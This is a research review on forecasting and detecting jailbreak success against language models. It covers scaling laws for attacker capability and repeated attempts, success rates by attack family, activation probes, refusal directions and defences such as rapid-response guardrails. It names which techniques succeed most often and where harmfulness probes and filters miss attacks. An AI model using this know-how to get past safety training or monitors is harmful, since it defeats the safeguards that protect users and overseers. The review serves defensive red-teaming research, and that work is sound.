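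Strange-looking text can get past safety training, as mismatched generalization predicts. But Hughes and colleagues suggest that changes to a prompt work by adding variety to the inputs, and so to the responses, and that no particular change matters much. When they resampled a prompt that had worked once, it worked again only about 20% of the time. Both explanations fit the data. For a defender, more safety training on odd text should fix the problem if specific kinds of odd text cause it, but might not if the cause is variety.

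### The capability gap

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) propose a numerical rule in which an attack's success depends on how capable the attacker is compared with the target. To measure this, they used language models as attackers, after removing the safety training from 22 open models so that they would cooperate. They ran four published attack methods, all of which imitate how people persuade models, on more than 600 attacker-target pairs with 29 targets.

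Each pair's success rate is the share of 50 harmful requests on which the attacker succeeded at least once in up to 25 attempts, using whichever of the four methods did best. Capability is the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. If the attacker scores $a$ and the target scores $t$, as fractions, the capability gap is

$$\delta=\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

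and for each target the team fitted the line

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{attack success rate})=k\,\delta+b.$$

The slope $k$ is how quickly success rises with the gap, and the intercept $b$ sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. The line becomes an S-shaped curve when success is plotted as a percentage.

For example, the target Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.41 on the exam, and its fitted values are $k=1.45$ and $b=-0.43$. The strongest attacker scored 0.62, which gives a gap of 0.85 and a predicted success rate of 69%. An attacker that scores 0.21 has a gap of −0.96 and a predicted rate of 14%.

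For forecasts, Panfilov and colleagues use a median curve with $k=1.73$ and $b=-0.79$, but the paper seems to present this curve incorrectly. If $b$ is the intercept in the formula above, an equally capable attacker should succeed 31% of the time. However, four early Llama models aside, 19 of the 23 intercepts in the paper's table of individual fits are positive, and their median of 1.23 corresponds to 77%. The curve agrees much better with the table if −0.79 is the gap at which success reaches 50%, which would give an equally capable attacker about 80%. The two readings can give very different forecasts, so it would be best to establish which is correct before using the curve.

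For the lines fitted to individual targets, $R^2$ (the share of the variation in outcomes that a fit accounts for) ranges from 0.41 to 0.81 on the logit scale. The paper's $R^2$ of 0.83 is for a different curve, which relates each target's capability to the highest success rate that any attacker achieved against it. That fit leaves out the four exceptions.

The exceptions are the three Llama 2 models and Llama-3-8B, which were much harder to break than expected from their exam scores. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that unusually heavy safety training is the reason. Llama 2 models are known to refuse even some harmless requests, and Llama-3-8B may have been trained against this type of attack. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

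I think the intercepts are a bigger problem for prediction than the four exceptions.

When attacker and target are equally capable, the fitted success rate is under 2% for Llama-2-7B and 95% for Qwen-2.5-32B. Even without the exceptions, the lowest rate is 18%. The capability gap explains a good deal about which attackers do better against a given target, but a defender with a new target doesn't know the success rate at equal capability until someone has attacked it.

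One can take the intercept from similar models, which reintroduces case-based prediction. Panfilov and colleagues fitted one curve per model family and compared the curves with results on closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. The Qwen2.5 curve matched those results well. The Llama 3 curve lies further to the right, so an attacker needs a larger advantage for the same success rate. The test was held out in that the closed models' results were not used to fit the Qwen curve, but they were needed to determine which family's curve to use.

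The rule held up better when the team changed the requests. On a second dataset of clearly harmful requests, success rates were higher and the curves were steeper but kept their shape. Stronger attack methods also moved the curves. A percentage from this rule therefore applies to a particular set of requests and methods, with a limit of about 25 attempts.

Panfilov and colleagues also forecast how often human attackers will succeed, assuming a person scores 0.898 on the exam. The predicted success rate falls steadily as models pass that level. This seems plausible for one person working alone with fixed skills, but people learn new exploits and reuse them, as Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge. A weak model trained specially in attacks could also do better than its exam score implies.

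The capability gap and mismatched generalization can lead to opposite predictions about a more capable target. In Wei and colleagues' results, the role-play prompt was less effective on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the encoded request was more effective. Panfilov and colleagues tested only attacks that rely on persuasion and similar tactics, so their rule probably applies to the role-play prompt but is of little use for the encoded request. A defender therefore has to know the type of attack before choosing a rule.

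### Repeated attempts

Other rules predict how success grows as an attacker keeps trying. They use the results of 100 or 1,000 attempts to estimate what 10,000 would achieve, so they can't help with an attack that nobody has run.

Hughes and colleagues fitted the share of requests broken within $N$ attempts with

$$-\log(\text{attack success rate})=a\,N^{-c}.$$

Once attacks have succeeded on most requests, the left side is close to the share of requests on which they have not yet succeeded, so that share shrinks as a power of $N$. If $c=0.5$, making 100 times as many attempts cuts the share to a tenth.

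They tested the formula by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and forecasting the attack success rate after 10,000. For text attacks, the forecasts missed by 4.4 percentage points on average. The forecasts were accurate for models where attacks had lower final success rates, but consistently too low where attacks succeeded more often, which is worse for a defender than forecasts that are too high.

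Overall success rises slowly with more attempts because requests differ in difficulty. For a single request that succeeds with probability $p$ per attempt, the chance that all $N$ attempts fail, $(1-p)^N$, shrinks exponentially. Suppose half of requests succeed on 10% of attempts and half on 0.1%. After 100 attempts, nearly all of the first half have succeeded at least once, but about 90% of the second half have not, so overall success is about 55%. If every request had the average chance of about 5%, overall success would be over 99%. The hardest requests determine the later part of the curve, and 100 attempts give little information about them.

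Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, therefore model the differences between requests directly. They assume that the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Averaging over it gives

$$\text{attack success rate}(N)=1-\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

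where $B$ is the Beta function. For large $N$ the unbroken share falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, so this is again a power law. Using 100 samples to predict success at 1,000 attempts, their estimator had a mean error of 1.66 points, against 12.04 for a baseline method.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that a strong attack can change the form of the curve. They added adversarial text to harmful requests, which they call prompt injection although it is a jailbreak. Their formula for the share unbroken after $k$ attempts is

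$$1-\Pi_k\approx C\,k^{-\nu}e^{-\mu k}.$$

$\mu$ depends on the safest requests. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, $\mu$ is zero and the power law remains. If every request has at least some minimum chance of succeeding, $\mu$ is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates. In the experiments, longer adversarial text tended to raise both $\nu$ and $\mu$. One OpenAI model stayed close to the power law under attack, while the small Llama-3.2-3B clearly deviated from it.

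The difference has a large effect on extrapolation but can be almost invisible in a small sample. With $C=4$ and $\nu=0.5$, the power law leaves 40% of requests unbroken after 100 attempts. Setting $\mu=0.001$ lowers that to 36%, a change that would be hard to detect in a test with a few hundred requests. After 10,000 attempts, the power law leaves 4% unbroken, while the formula with $\mu=0.001$ leaves about two in a million.

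In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes both forms. In tests on 400 harmful requests, the exponent of the supposed power law kept rising, from 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred. Biroli explains this with a model in which each request has its own barrier to a harmful answer. The barriers follow a bell curve, so extremely safe requests are rarer than under a Beta distribution, and the share of requests still unbroken falls faster and faster.

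On this account, the exponential part can come from the size of the test set. Any finite set of requests has a hardest one, and once attacks have succeeded on all the others, the curve tracks only that request. A single request's survival is always exponential. Biroli checked this by taking random subsets of the 400 requests. Each subset followed the general curve until its hardest request dominated, which happened later in larger subsets.

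Biroli's law also extrapolated better. After fitting on at most 100 variants per request, it predicted the share of requests still unbroken at up to 10,000 variants on two Qwen models, and was typically off by a factor of 1.2. Feng and colleagues' method was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. This is good evidence against a fixed exponent. The evidence against Halder and colleagues is weaker, because Biroli mostly added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt and did not repeat their attacks. A strong attack could still give every request a minimum chance of success.

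These curves also measure how often a judge flags responses, which can differ from how often the responses are harmful. In a human audit of one Qwen model's responses, only 14% of those flagged by Biroli's main judge were actually harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the HarmBench classifier. The law extrapolated well with either judge's labels, so extrapolating well doesn't show that it predicts harm.

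*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a case where the Beta method fails. With an attack that combines several techniques, some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and a long tail of others succeeded rarely. No single Beta curve fitted both groups. Many requests also never succeeded in 100 attempts, so the analysis needed a separate group with zero probability of success. But 100 failures can't show whether those requests are impossible to break or just very hard, which a defender would want to know.

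### Averages by attack family

The simplest rule of all is to sort attacks into families and expect a new attack to do as well as its family usually does. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, collected data that shows how far this gets. They asked 48 master's students in Rome to attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian-English model, in two-hour sessions. The students produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 (13.6%) succeeded, and the team labelled each with the techniques it contained:

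| Family | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning (misleading examples or gradual escalation within the conversation) | 198 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict | 624 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 9.4% |

The team separately counted attacks that relied on triggers found earlier by automated search. These attacks succeeded in 12 of 51 conversations (23.5%). Plain requests with no technique succeeded in 7 of 110 (6.4%).

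The differences between families are small and uncertain. If conversations are treated as independent, the 95% confidence intervals are about 13% to 23% for data poisoning and 5% to 15% for encoding. These intervals overlap, and chance tends to exaggerate the difference because these are the highest and lowest of seven families.

Even if the rates were exact, they would barely help a defender predict whether a single attempt will succeed. Attacks failed in 83% of the data-poisoning conversations and 91% of the encoding ones, so the best prediction is failure for both families. Ranking every data-poisoning conversation as more likely to succeed than every encoding one gives an AUROC of only 0.58 across these two families.

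Part of the reason is that families contain very different techniques. Dictating how the answer begins succeeded in 31.1% of the conversations that used it, while the goal-conflict family it belongs to averaged 11.9%. Gradual escalation, used on its own, succeeded in 12 of 36 conversations, about twice the rate for data poisoning as a whole. Success rates can therefore differ more between techniques in one family than between the family averages.

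Success rates also depend on the attacker's task. The students had nine tasks, ranging from obtaining harmful information to making the model reveal a hidden word. When the task was to get around an arbitrary restriction in the model's instructions, 48% of attempts succeeded. A family of attacks that students happened to use more often on that task would look stronger than it is.

Most conversations also mixed techniques. Those with at least one of the seven family labels had about 1.9 of them on average, so one success often counts toward two families, and the table can't show which technique was responsible.

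Giarrusso and colleagues link their encoding family to mismatched generalization and their goal conflict family to competing objectives, the weaknesses that Wei and colleagues proposed. Both families did worse than average on Minerva. Encoding may have done worse because a 7B model can't read much encoded text, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but this is only a guess without testing harmless requests in each encoding. On GPT-4, Wei and colleagues' encoded request succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 22% for the dictated opening. A ranking of families on one model is therefore a poor guide to their ranking on another.

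Someone has to assign a new attack to a family before using the family's average. Giarrusso and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 could name the techniques in successful jailbreaks. It found 22% of the correct family labels on its own and 26% with the taxonomy in its prompt. It detected that an attack was under way in 65.9% of 91 successful jailbreaks without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. The test included no harmless conversations, so it didn't measure false positives.

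## Predicting success when the attack family is new

If an attack's family isn't on record, there is no average success rate for that family. A defender who runs the target model can still feed it the new prompt and examine its activations before it responds. If successful attacks of very different kinds produce a common pattern in those activations, a probe trained on old families could predict whether an attack from a new family will succeed.

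### Probes trained on past outcomes

To test this, Kirch and colleagues applied their 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and ran the prompts on five open models. For each model, they trained probes to predict whether the HarmBench classifier would label the response a success. The probes used only the activations at the prompt's last token (a word or part of a word). One type of probe was a logistic regression, and the other two were small neural networks, which can also pick up non-linear patterns.

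Most attempts fail, so the team balanced the data to contain equal numbers of successes and failures. They tested the probes on a random split and then on each of the ten most successful methods in turn, leaving that method out of the training data. The ranges in this table cover the three types of probe:

| Model | Success rate of all attempts | Accuracy on known methods | Mean accuracy on held-out methods |
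|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 5.6% | 70–77% | 47–61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 86–88% | 55–62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.8% | 81–83% | 55–64% |
| Ministral 8B (from Mistral) | 35.9% | 87–89% | 74–79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.4% | 79–81% | 41–51% |

Accuracy fell on every model, and on Qwen it fell to about chance or below. No type of probe was best on all five models, so a more flexible probe doesn't solve the problem. Accuracy also varied a lot around the means. It passed 80% on nearly half of the held-out sets for Ministral, but on almost none for Qwen.

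Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. They add that a universal feature could still exist in a form their probes can't detect.

### Doing worse than guessing

The mean accuracy of 41% is below the 50% expected from a coin toss, and chance can't explain much of the shortfall. Each held-out set contained at least 300 attempts, so the standard error of its accuracy is at most 3 percentage points.

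One possible cause is a change in the success rate. Suppose a probe was trained on balanced data, and a new method then succeeds in 30 of 300 attempts. The probe gives each of the 30 successes a score of 0.9 and each of the 270 failures a score of 0.7. The ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 1, but every score is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the probe predicts success every time and is correct on only 10% of attempts.

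This probably affected Kirch and colleagues' results. Nearly all their held-out sets have exactly 300 attempts, one per request, so the researchers seem to have balanced the training data but not the held-out attempts. If so, 50% is the wrong baseline. Always predicting failure would stop no attacks, but it would have been more accurate than the probes on both Llama 3.2 and Gemma. No method succeeded more than 14% of the time on Llama 3.2, so this prediction would have been right at least 86% of the time, compared with 55–64% for the probes. On Gemma, it would have been right at least 65% of the time.

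The same effect could inflate the probes' accuracy on Ministral. Its most successful method worked on more than 90% of requests, so a probe that predicted success for all of them would look very accurate without distinguishing between attempts. Kirch and colleagues point out that Ministral lacks explicit safety fine-tuning, which may make its failures more uniform. The Ministral probes also had more data because successes were common. The balanced set held roughly 5,700 attempts, compared with about 1,000 for Llama 3.2. Any of these could explain why Ministral is the exception.

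A probe can also do worse than guessing if a pattern it learned reverses in the new attack family. Suppose its training data is mostly encoded requests, only some of which the target model can read. The model can't help with a request it can't read, so the only encoded requests that succeed are those whose harmful content it has decoded. The probe learns that signs of harmful content predict success. The defender then applies the probe to role-play attacks, all of which the model can read, and the model refuses when the harmful content is obvious. Signs of harmful content now predict failure, so the probe ranks the attempts backwards.

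A better threshold would fix only the first problem, although choosing one requires some idea of how often the new attack succeeds. AUROC can show which of the two problems occurred, but accuracy figures like Kirch and colleagues' can't.

### Harmfulness scores that rank successes backwards

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) did measure AUROC in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, and they found that a score trained to tell harmful requests from harmless ones ranked jailbreaks backward. Developers usually validate such scores on the task they were trained for, but doing well on it does not ensure that a score will catch the jailbreaks that work.

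Luo and colleagues computed a harmfulness score from attention, the weights that control how much one part of a text influences the processing of another. They inserted a short marker at a fixed place before the user's message and measured the attention from the end of the prompt to the marker. The fixed place keeps the text an exploit adds from moving the point of measurement. A classifier trained on a public set of harmful and harmless prompts turned these attention values into the score. On held-out prompts from the same set, its AUROC was 0.985.

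They then tested 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests on Llama-3.1-8B, each once in plain form and once with one of five exploits, such as role-play or a research pretext. The model answered without the marker in its prompt, and a guardrail model, Llama Guard 3, judged the responses. The exploits raised the success rate of the harmful requests from 5% to 27%. They also shifted those requests' scores toward safe, and the score's AUROC for distinguishing harmful and harmless requests fell from 0.936 to 0.803.

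The harmfulness score still detects harmful requests fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.803. But among the 100 harmful requests with an exploit, its AUROC for telling the 27 successes from the 73 failures was 0.220 (95% confidence interval 0.109 to 0.343), so a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success about 78% of the time.

As a result, a filter that uses the score, with a threshold that wrongly blocks 5.7% of harmless prompts, blocks 31 of the 73 attacks that would have failed anyway and only 4 of the 27 that would have succeeded. The success rate among the attacks that get through rises from 27% to 35%. The filter still reduces the number of successful attacks from 27 to 23, which is about 2.6 times as many as it would stop by blocking 5.7% of all prompts at random.

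Part of the explanation could be that some requests are mild. A borderline request would get a low harmfulness score, and the model would also be more willing to answer it, with or without an exploit. The ranking was also backwards for plain requests, with an AUROC of 0.128, although only five of those succeeded. But mildness can't be the full explanation. Luo and colleagues found that the ranking was still backwards among the 95 requests that had failed in plain form, 23 of which succeeded with an exploit. The AUROC for these was 0.254. Lower scores were also still associated with success after they controlled for the plain request's score and the type of exploit.

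Inverting the harmfulness score would give an AUROC of 0.78 for predicting success. The inverted score could help a defender rank prompts already known to be harmful requests. It would be useless as a filter on ordinary traffic, because harmless prompts have the lowest harmfulness scores and the filter would block them first.

The inversion isn't equally strong everywhere, either. On a Qwen model the AUROC was 0.163, but on a Mistral model it was 0.491, which is close to guessing. The Mistral model already complied with 68% of the plain requests, so the exploits had little left to change. Luo and colleagues also ran seven published attack methods against Llama:

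| Attack method | AUROC for success |
|---|---|
| Suffix found by automated search | 0.19 |
| Prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm | 0.20 |
| Strategies that an attacking model accumulates | 0.28 |
| Tree search by an attacking model | 0.31 |
| Many random variants | 0.35 |
| Many example dialogues | 0.48 |
| Repeated rewording by an attacking model | 0.48 |

None of the seven is clearly above 0.5, and the pooled figure is 0.313. With a second judge, the figure for random variants rises to 0.54. The harmfulness score therefore predicts success poorly in every case, but a defender couldn't count on it being consistently wrong for a new family.

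### Why harmfulness and success come apart

Luo and colleagues suggest that an exploit can weaken the features that a harmfulness score relies on while separately changing whatever makes the model comply. They call this a hypothesis because their experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

Studies of model internals give it some support. Researchers often look for a *direction* that corresponds to a concept. To find one for harmfulness, they average the activations over many harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless ones:

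$$v=\overline{h}_{\text{harmful}}-\overline{h}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

The product $v\cdot h$ then measures how strongly the activations $h$ of a new prompt express the concept. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) describes two such directions, one for whether a request is harmful and one for whether the model is about to refuse. Some jailbreaks reduce the refusal signal without fully removing the harmfulness signal.

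Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals for three kinds of successful attack on Llama-3.1-8B, just before the model began to respond:

| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play as an unrestricted persona | high | low |
| Rewording by another model | low | high |
| Request disguised as code | low | low |

A filter based on the harmfulness signal would catch the role-play attacks and miss the other two families. In a mixed set of attacks, the relationship between signal and success therefore depends on which families work on the target model. This varies by model. For example, Wei and colleagues' role-play prompt often worked on GPT-4 but never on Claude. A score could therefore rank families correctly on one model and in reverse order on another.

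The second row is odd because those attacks succeeded despite a high refusal signal. Chua and colleagues also found that for the first two attacks, both signals were strong once the model was writing its answer, when it was apparently too late to refuse. They measured only successful jailbreaks, so their results can't show whether either signal separates successes from failures within one kind of attack.

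### Signals that fade before the last token

Kirch and colleagues' probes use only the last token position of the prompt. This saves computation but may miss information at earlier positions.

Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, trained last-token probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts and then tested them on harmful requests with and without an exploit. The probes caught about 95% of the plain requests but fewer of the same requests with an exploit, as the second column shows:

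| Model | Last-token probe: attacks caught | Last-token probe: false positives | Whole-prompt method: attacks caught | Whole-prompt method: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 23.0% | 98.1% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9% | 32.5% | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 63.6% | 36.0% | 97.0% | 6.0% |

The false positives are on harmless prompts that merely sound sensitive, so these rates are higher than a defender would see on ordinary traffic.

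Making the probes larger didn't reliably help. Doda then applied the same probes at every position in the prompt. In 279 of the missed attacks, the original harmful request was still a recognisable stretch of text. The probe gave that stretch a high score in all 279, but the signal had faded by the last token.

The obvious remedy is to flag a prompt if any position has a high score, but this flagged every harmless test prompt as well as every attack. What worked better was to look at how the activations change along the whole prompt. Doda fitted one simple statistical model to such sequences from harmful prompts and another to sequences from harmless ones, then scored each new prompt by

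$$\frac{\log H(z)-\log B(z)}{T},$$

where $z$ is the sequence of simplified activations at the prompt's $T$ positions, $H(z)$ is its probability under the model fitted to harmful prompts and $B(z)$ is its probability under the model fitted to harmless ones. A high score means that the sequence looks more like those from harmful prompts. The last two columns of the table show the results. Doda fitted both models and set the threshold without using any jailbreaks, so every exploit in the test was new to the method.

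This is good evidence that last-token probes can miss harmful requests that are detectable from the activations, but Doda didn't record which attacks worked, so it isn't evidence about predicting success. A method that uses the whole prompt might improve on Kirch and colleagues' results for new families, but testing this would require training it on attack outcomes. Given Luo and colleagues' results, better detection of harmful requests could easily leave predictions of success as bad as before.

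### Evidence for a shared mechanism

Other researchers have found that very different jailbreaks have similar effects inside the model. This work builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which found that removing one direction from a model's activations nearly eliminated refusals in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, asked whether jailbreaks work by suppressing this direction, which they call the refusal feature. They ran four attacks on three models: an automated search for a suffix, rewording of the request by a language model, a genetic algorithm, and a set of human-written templates. On average, all four moved the activations of harmful requests in a similar way, toward those of harmless ones.

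They then restored the feature in attacks that had succeeded. If $\hat r$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the intervention replaces the activations $h$ with

$$h'=h-\hat r\,(\hat r\cdot h)+\bar r.$$

The second term removes the value that remains along the refusal direction after the attack. The third, $\bar r$, adds the average value for the same kind of harmful request without an attack. This replacement made all four attacks mostly ineffective. Yu and colleagues conclude that the attacks share a universal mechanism.

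Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested more kinds of attack, 25 in all, on four older chat models. For each type that worked well, they computed a "jailbreak vector", the average change in activations when the jailbreak is added to a request. They then subtracted one type's vector from the model's activations while it responded to successful attacks of every such type.

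All the attacks had succeeded before a vector was subtracted. With most of the vectors, fewer than 5% still succeeded, and with the least effective one, 14% did. When a random vector of the same length was subtracted instead, between 57% and 71% still succeeded. The effect carried over between attack types that look nothing alike, such as stylistic constraints and unreadable suffixes, and between the classes that Wei and colleagues call competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

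Ball and colleagues also added the vectors to plain harmful requests, and between 27% and 93% of the requests then succeeded, depending on the vector and model. With a random vector, at most 19% succeeded.

### Blocking an attack without predicting it

These results are compatible with those of Kirch and colleagues, even though a shared mechanism would suggest that a probe trained on some jailbreaks should work on others. Yu's and Ball's teams tested whether an intervention stops attacks that had succeeded, while Kirch's team tested whether a probe can tell successful attacks from failed ones. A direction that is very good for stopping attacks can be useless for telling which ones succeed.

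Suppose that a model refuses whenever $f+g>0$, where $f$ is the shared refusal signal and $g$ covers everything else that affects refusal. A plain harmful request has $f=4$. Attack A lowers $f$ to −1 and has $g=0$, so the sum is −1 and the attack succeeds. Attack B lowers $f$ to −2 but has $g=3$, so the sum is 1 and the model refuses. If a defender restores $f$ to 4, the sums become 4 and 7 and the model refuses in both cases, so the defense works. But anyone who used $f$ to predict the original outcomes would wrongly expect B to be more likely to succeed than A, because B lowers $f$ more.

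Ball and colleagues' own data look a bit like this. Most of their effective jailbreaks suppressed the representation of harmfulness in the model's activations, but the amount of suppression didn't match the success rate. An attack that hides the request among poetry tasks was one of the two most suppressive, yet it succeeded only 33% of the time on one Vicuna model. A role-play attack on a Qwen model caused less suppression and succeeded 97% of the time.

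The jailbreak vectors are also only partly similar. The cosine between two vectors was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. At a cosine of 0.5, only a quarter of one vector's squared length lies along the other. Subtracting that common part may be enough to bring refusals back, while the rest still affects which attacks succeed.

Interventions also succeed more easily than probes because they can push a model too far toward refusal. Ball and colleagues made a model refuse harmless questions by adding a harmfulness direction to its activations. A strong enough push toward refusal can presumably stop almost any attack, whatever made it work. A test that includes only successful jailbreaks therefore can't show whether the intervention acted on the cause of each success or just overrode it.

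The closest comparison is on Gemma-7B, which both Yu's and Kirch's teams used with overlapping sets of attacks. Restoring the refusal feature disabled all four of Yu's attacks on this model, while Kirch's probes averaged between 47% and 61% on attacks they weren't trained on. This is consistent with blocking carrying over to new attack families better than prediction does, but the experiments differ too much for the comparison to be conclusive.

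Kirch and colleagues found something similar in a single study. They used their probes to adjust the models' activations on 100 plain harmful requests, while trying to preserve the models' general abilities. Without adjustment, the models complied with 21% of the requests on average. Pushing the activations toward what the best probe associated with failed jailbreaks reduced this to 4.8%, and pushing them the other way raised it to 41%. Probes of the same types had predicted poorly on held-out methods, so the features they identified affect compliance but weren't enough to forecast the outcome of an unfamiliar attack.

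The backward ranking in Luo and colleagues' study fits the idea of a shared mechanism. If jailbreaks work by making a harmful request look harmless to the model, the attempts that do this best should succeed more often and get lower harmfulness scores. Ball and colleagues found that suppression doesn't track success, but they mostly compared different types of attack. Luo and colleagues compared individual attempts, and the ranking remained backwards after they adjusted for differences between the types (AUROC 0.333). Suppression may therefore help determine which requests succeed with a given attack but be of little use for predicting which attack is strongest.

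The two sides conflict only in their strongest wording. Kirch and colleagues describe the features behind different jailbreaks as "distinct, non-overlapping", which is hard to reconcile with vectors that work across so many jailbreak types. Yu and colleagues' "universal mechanism" suggests that little else matters, but the failures on held-out methods suggest otherwise. A shared component plus a large attack-specific one would explain both sets of results.

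A defender who only needs to block attacks may not need to predict which ones would succeed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, that reduced the attack success rate to about 1.4% when it used activations from all layers. Such a probe can be an excellent defence even if its score doesn't predict which attacks would have worked without it. The score would then be a bad way to decide which of several new attacks to investigate first.

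### New attacks that resemble old ones

The results look better when the new attack is more similar to past attacks. Luo and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict success directly, using the same attention features as the harmfulness score. Its AUROC for success on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.930 when all five types of exploit appeared in training, and 0.875 when they held out the type being tested. A baseline that predicted from each type's success rate scored 0.156 lower than the 0.930, so the classifier had learned more than which exploits usually work.

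Kirch and colleagues' probes had an average accuracy of only 55–62% on held-out methods with the same model. Some of the gap between this and Luo and colleagues' result probably comes from the measure, because AUROC, unlike accuracy, isn't affected when a new method's success rate differs from those in the training data. Luo and colleagues' five exploits are also more alike, since all are short English templates that give the model a reason to comply, whereas Kirch's 35 methods include encodings, misspellings, fake dialogues and machine-made suffixes. A held-out template from Luo's five is arguably closer to a new variant than to a new family.

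The 0.875 figure is also uncertain because it depends on only 27 successes. Three of the five exploit types succeeded only twice each, and the other two account for the remaining 21. A second judge counted only 14 successes, too few to tell whether the classifier does better than a list of success rates by type.

On 350 more varied jailbreak prompts from a public collection, a success-trained classifier had an AUROC of 0.725, against 0.651 for a simple model that used only the words in the prompt. The internal features therefore improved prediction, but much of the classifier's performance could be matched from the text alone. The harmfulness score had an AUROC of 0.359 on the same prompts, and its gap from the success-trained classifier is a strong reason to train on outcomes when the aim is to predict them.

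Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Distillability of LLM Security Logic*, used only one attack family. Its prompts can present the same harmful question in many forms, and the success rate varies a lot between forms. The team wrote 75 prompts for each of 80 questions and ran each prompt 20 times on three target models. They trained a small language model as a proxy for each target. Given two prompts for the same question, the proxy had to pick the one with the higher success rate.

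On 20 questions absent from training, the predictor chose correctly for 79% of pairs with a Llama target, 73% with Qwen and 69% with GPT-4o mini. Guessing would give 50%. When the questions had appeared in training and only the prompts were new, accuracy was 83–84% for all three targets. Both tests left out pairs whose success rates differed by less than 20 percentage points, so accuracy would be lower on randomly chosen pairs.

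The proxy did this from the text alone, without the target's activations. It was even better at predicting which prompt the target would answer at length rather than with a short refusal, and was right 79–91% of the time on new questions. Success may therefore be hard to predict partly because it depends on whether the judge considers a long answer harmful.

Predicting the success rate directly was only about 60% accurate, much worse than comparing pairs of prompts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to differences between topics. The same form of attack might nearly always fail on one topic and succeed half the time on another, so a proxy that has learned which forms work better still can't predict how often they will succeed on a new topic. Comparing two prompts for the same question avoids this problem because both share a topic. A defender facing a new attack family has the same difficulty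 predicting success rates and, without any recorded outcomes from that family, also has no evidence of which of its forms work better.

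## Experiments that run similarity and rule methods side by side

Few researchers have run case-based and rule-based methods on the same attacks. The closest comparison is a 2024 benchmark of five defences. Later studies add hand-written rules to trained detectors, add stored attacks to a set of rules, or turn a written list of forbidden content into training data. Nearly all of this work measures how well methods detect or block attacks, and none of it measures how well they forecast which attacks will succeed. The results can still show which methods keep working when attacks change.

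### Five defences against the same six strategies

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, assumed that some jailbreaks will always get through, and tested how well a defender can block a strategy after seeing only a few successful examples of it. Their benchmark, RapidResponseBench, covers six strategies:

- an attacking model rewrites the request
- the request is part of a coding or table-completion task
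- the prompt asks for a warning in place of a refusal
- the prompt contains many example dialogues
- the conversation escalates gradually
- the request is in code

The targets were GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each behind a guardrail, Llama Guard 2, that screens inputs.

A few examples are not much to train on, so the team had a language model generate more. The model summarised the strategy behind one observed jailbreak, then wrote a prompt applying it to a different harmful request. It made 1,000 attempts per strategy, although many didn't reproduce the strategy faithfully. All five defences could use both the generated attacks and the real ones.

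Two of the defences compare a new prompt with past attacks. One retrieves the five most similar attacks and shows them to the guardrail as examples. The other converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trains a logistic regression to separate attacks from harmless prompts.

In the rule-based defence, a language model writes a text pattern for each known attack and revises it until it matches that attack but none of a set of harmless prompts. The system then blocks any new prompt that matches a pattern. Each pattern comes from a single attack and describes only its text, so if the patterns fail on new attacks, that isn't evidence against rules that explain why attacks work, such as mismatched generalization.

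The other two defences combine cases and rules. For one, the team fine-tuned the guardrail (trained it further) on 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and as many harmless prompts. For the other, a language model writes a reminder that makes the target refuse a known attack, and the system adds that reminder to new prompts that resemble the attack.

With one example of each strategy, the fine-tuned guardrail cut the average attack success rate more than 240-fold on new requests that used the same strategies, and more than 15-fold on held-out variants of those strategies. The text patterns also cut it more than 15-fold on the known strategies, but they and the embedding classifier lost the most effectiveness on the variants. Retrieval lost less, and the reminders sometimes worked better on the variants than on the original strategies.

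Retrieval and the embedding classifier use the same embedding model, so the embeddings alone can't explain why one held up better. The guardrail receives the full text of the retrieved attacks and may detect a shared technique even if the wording differs. It had also been trained to recognise harmful requests before it was given any of these examples.

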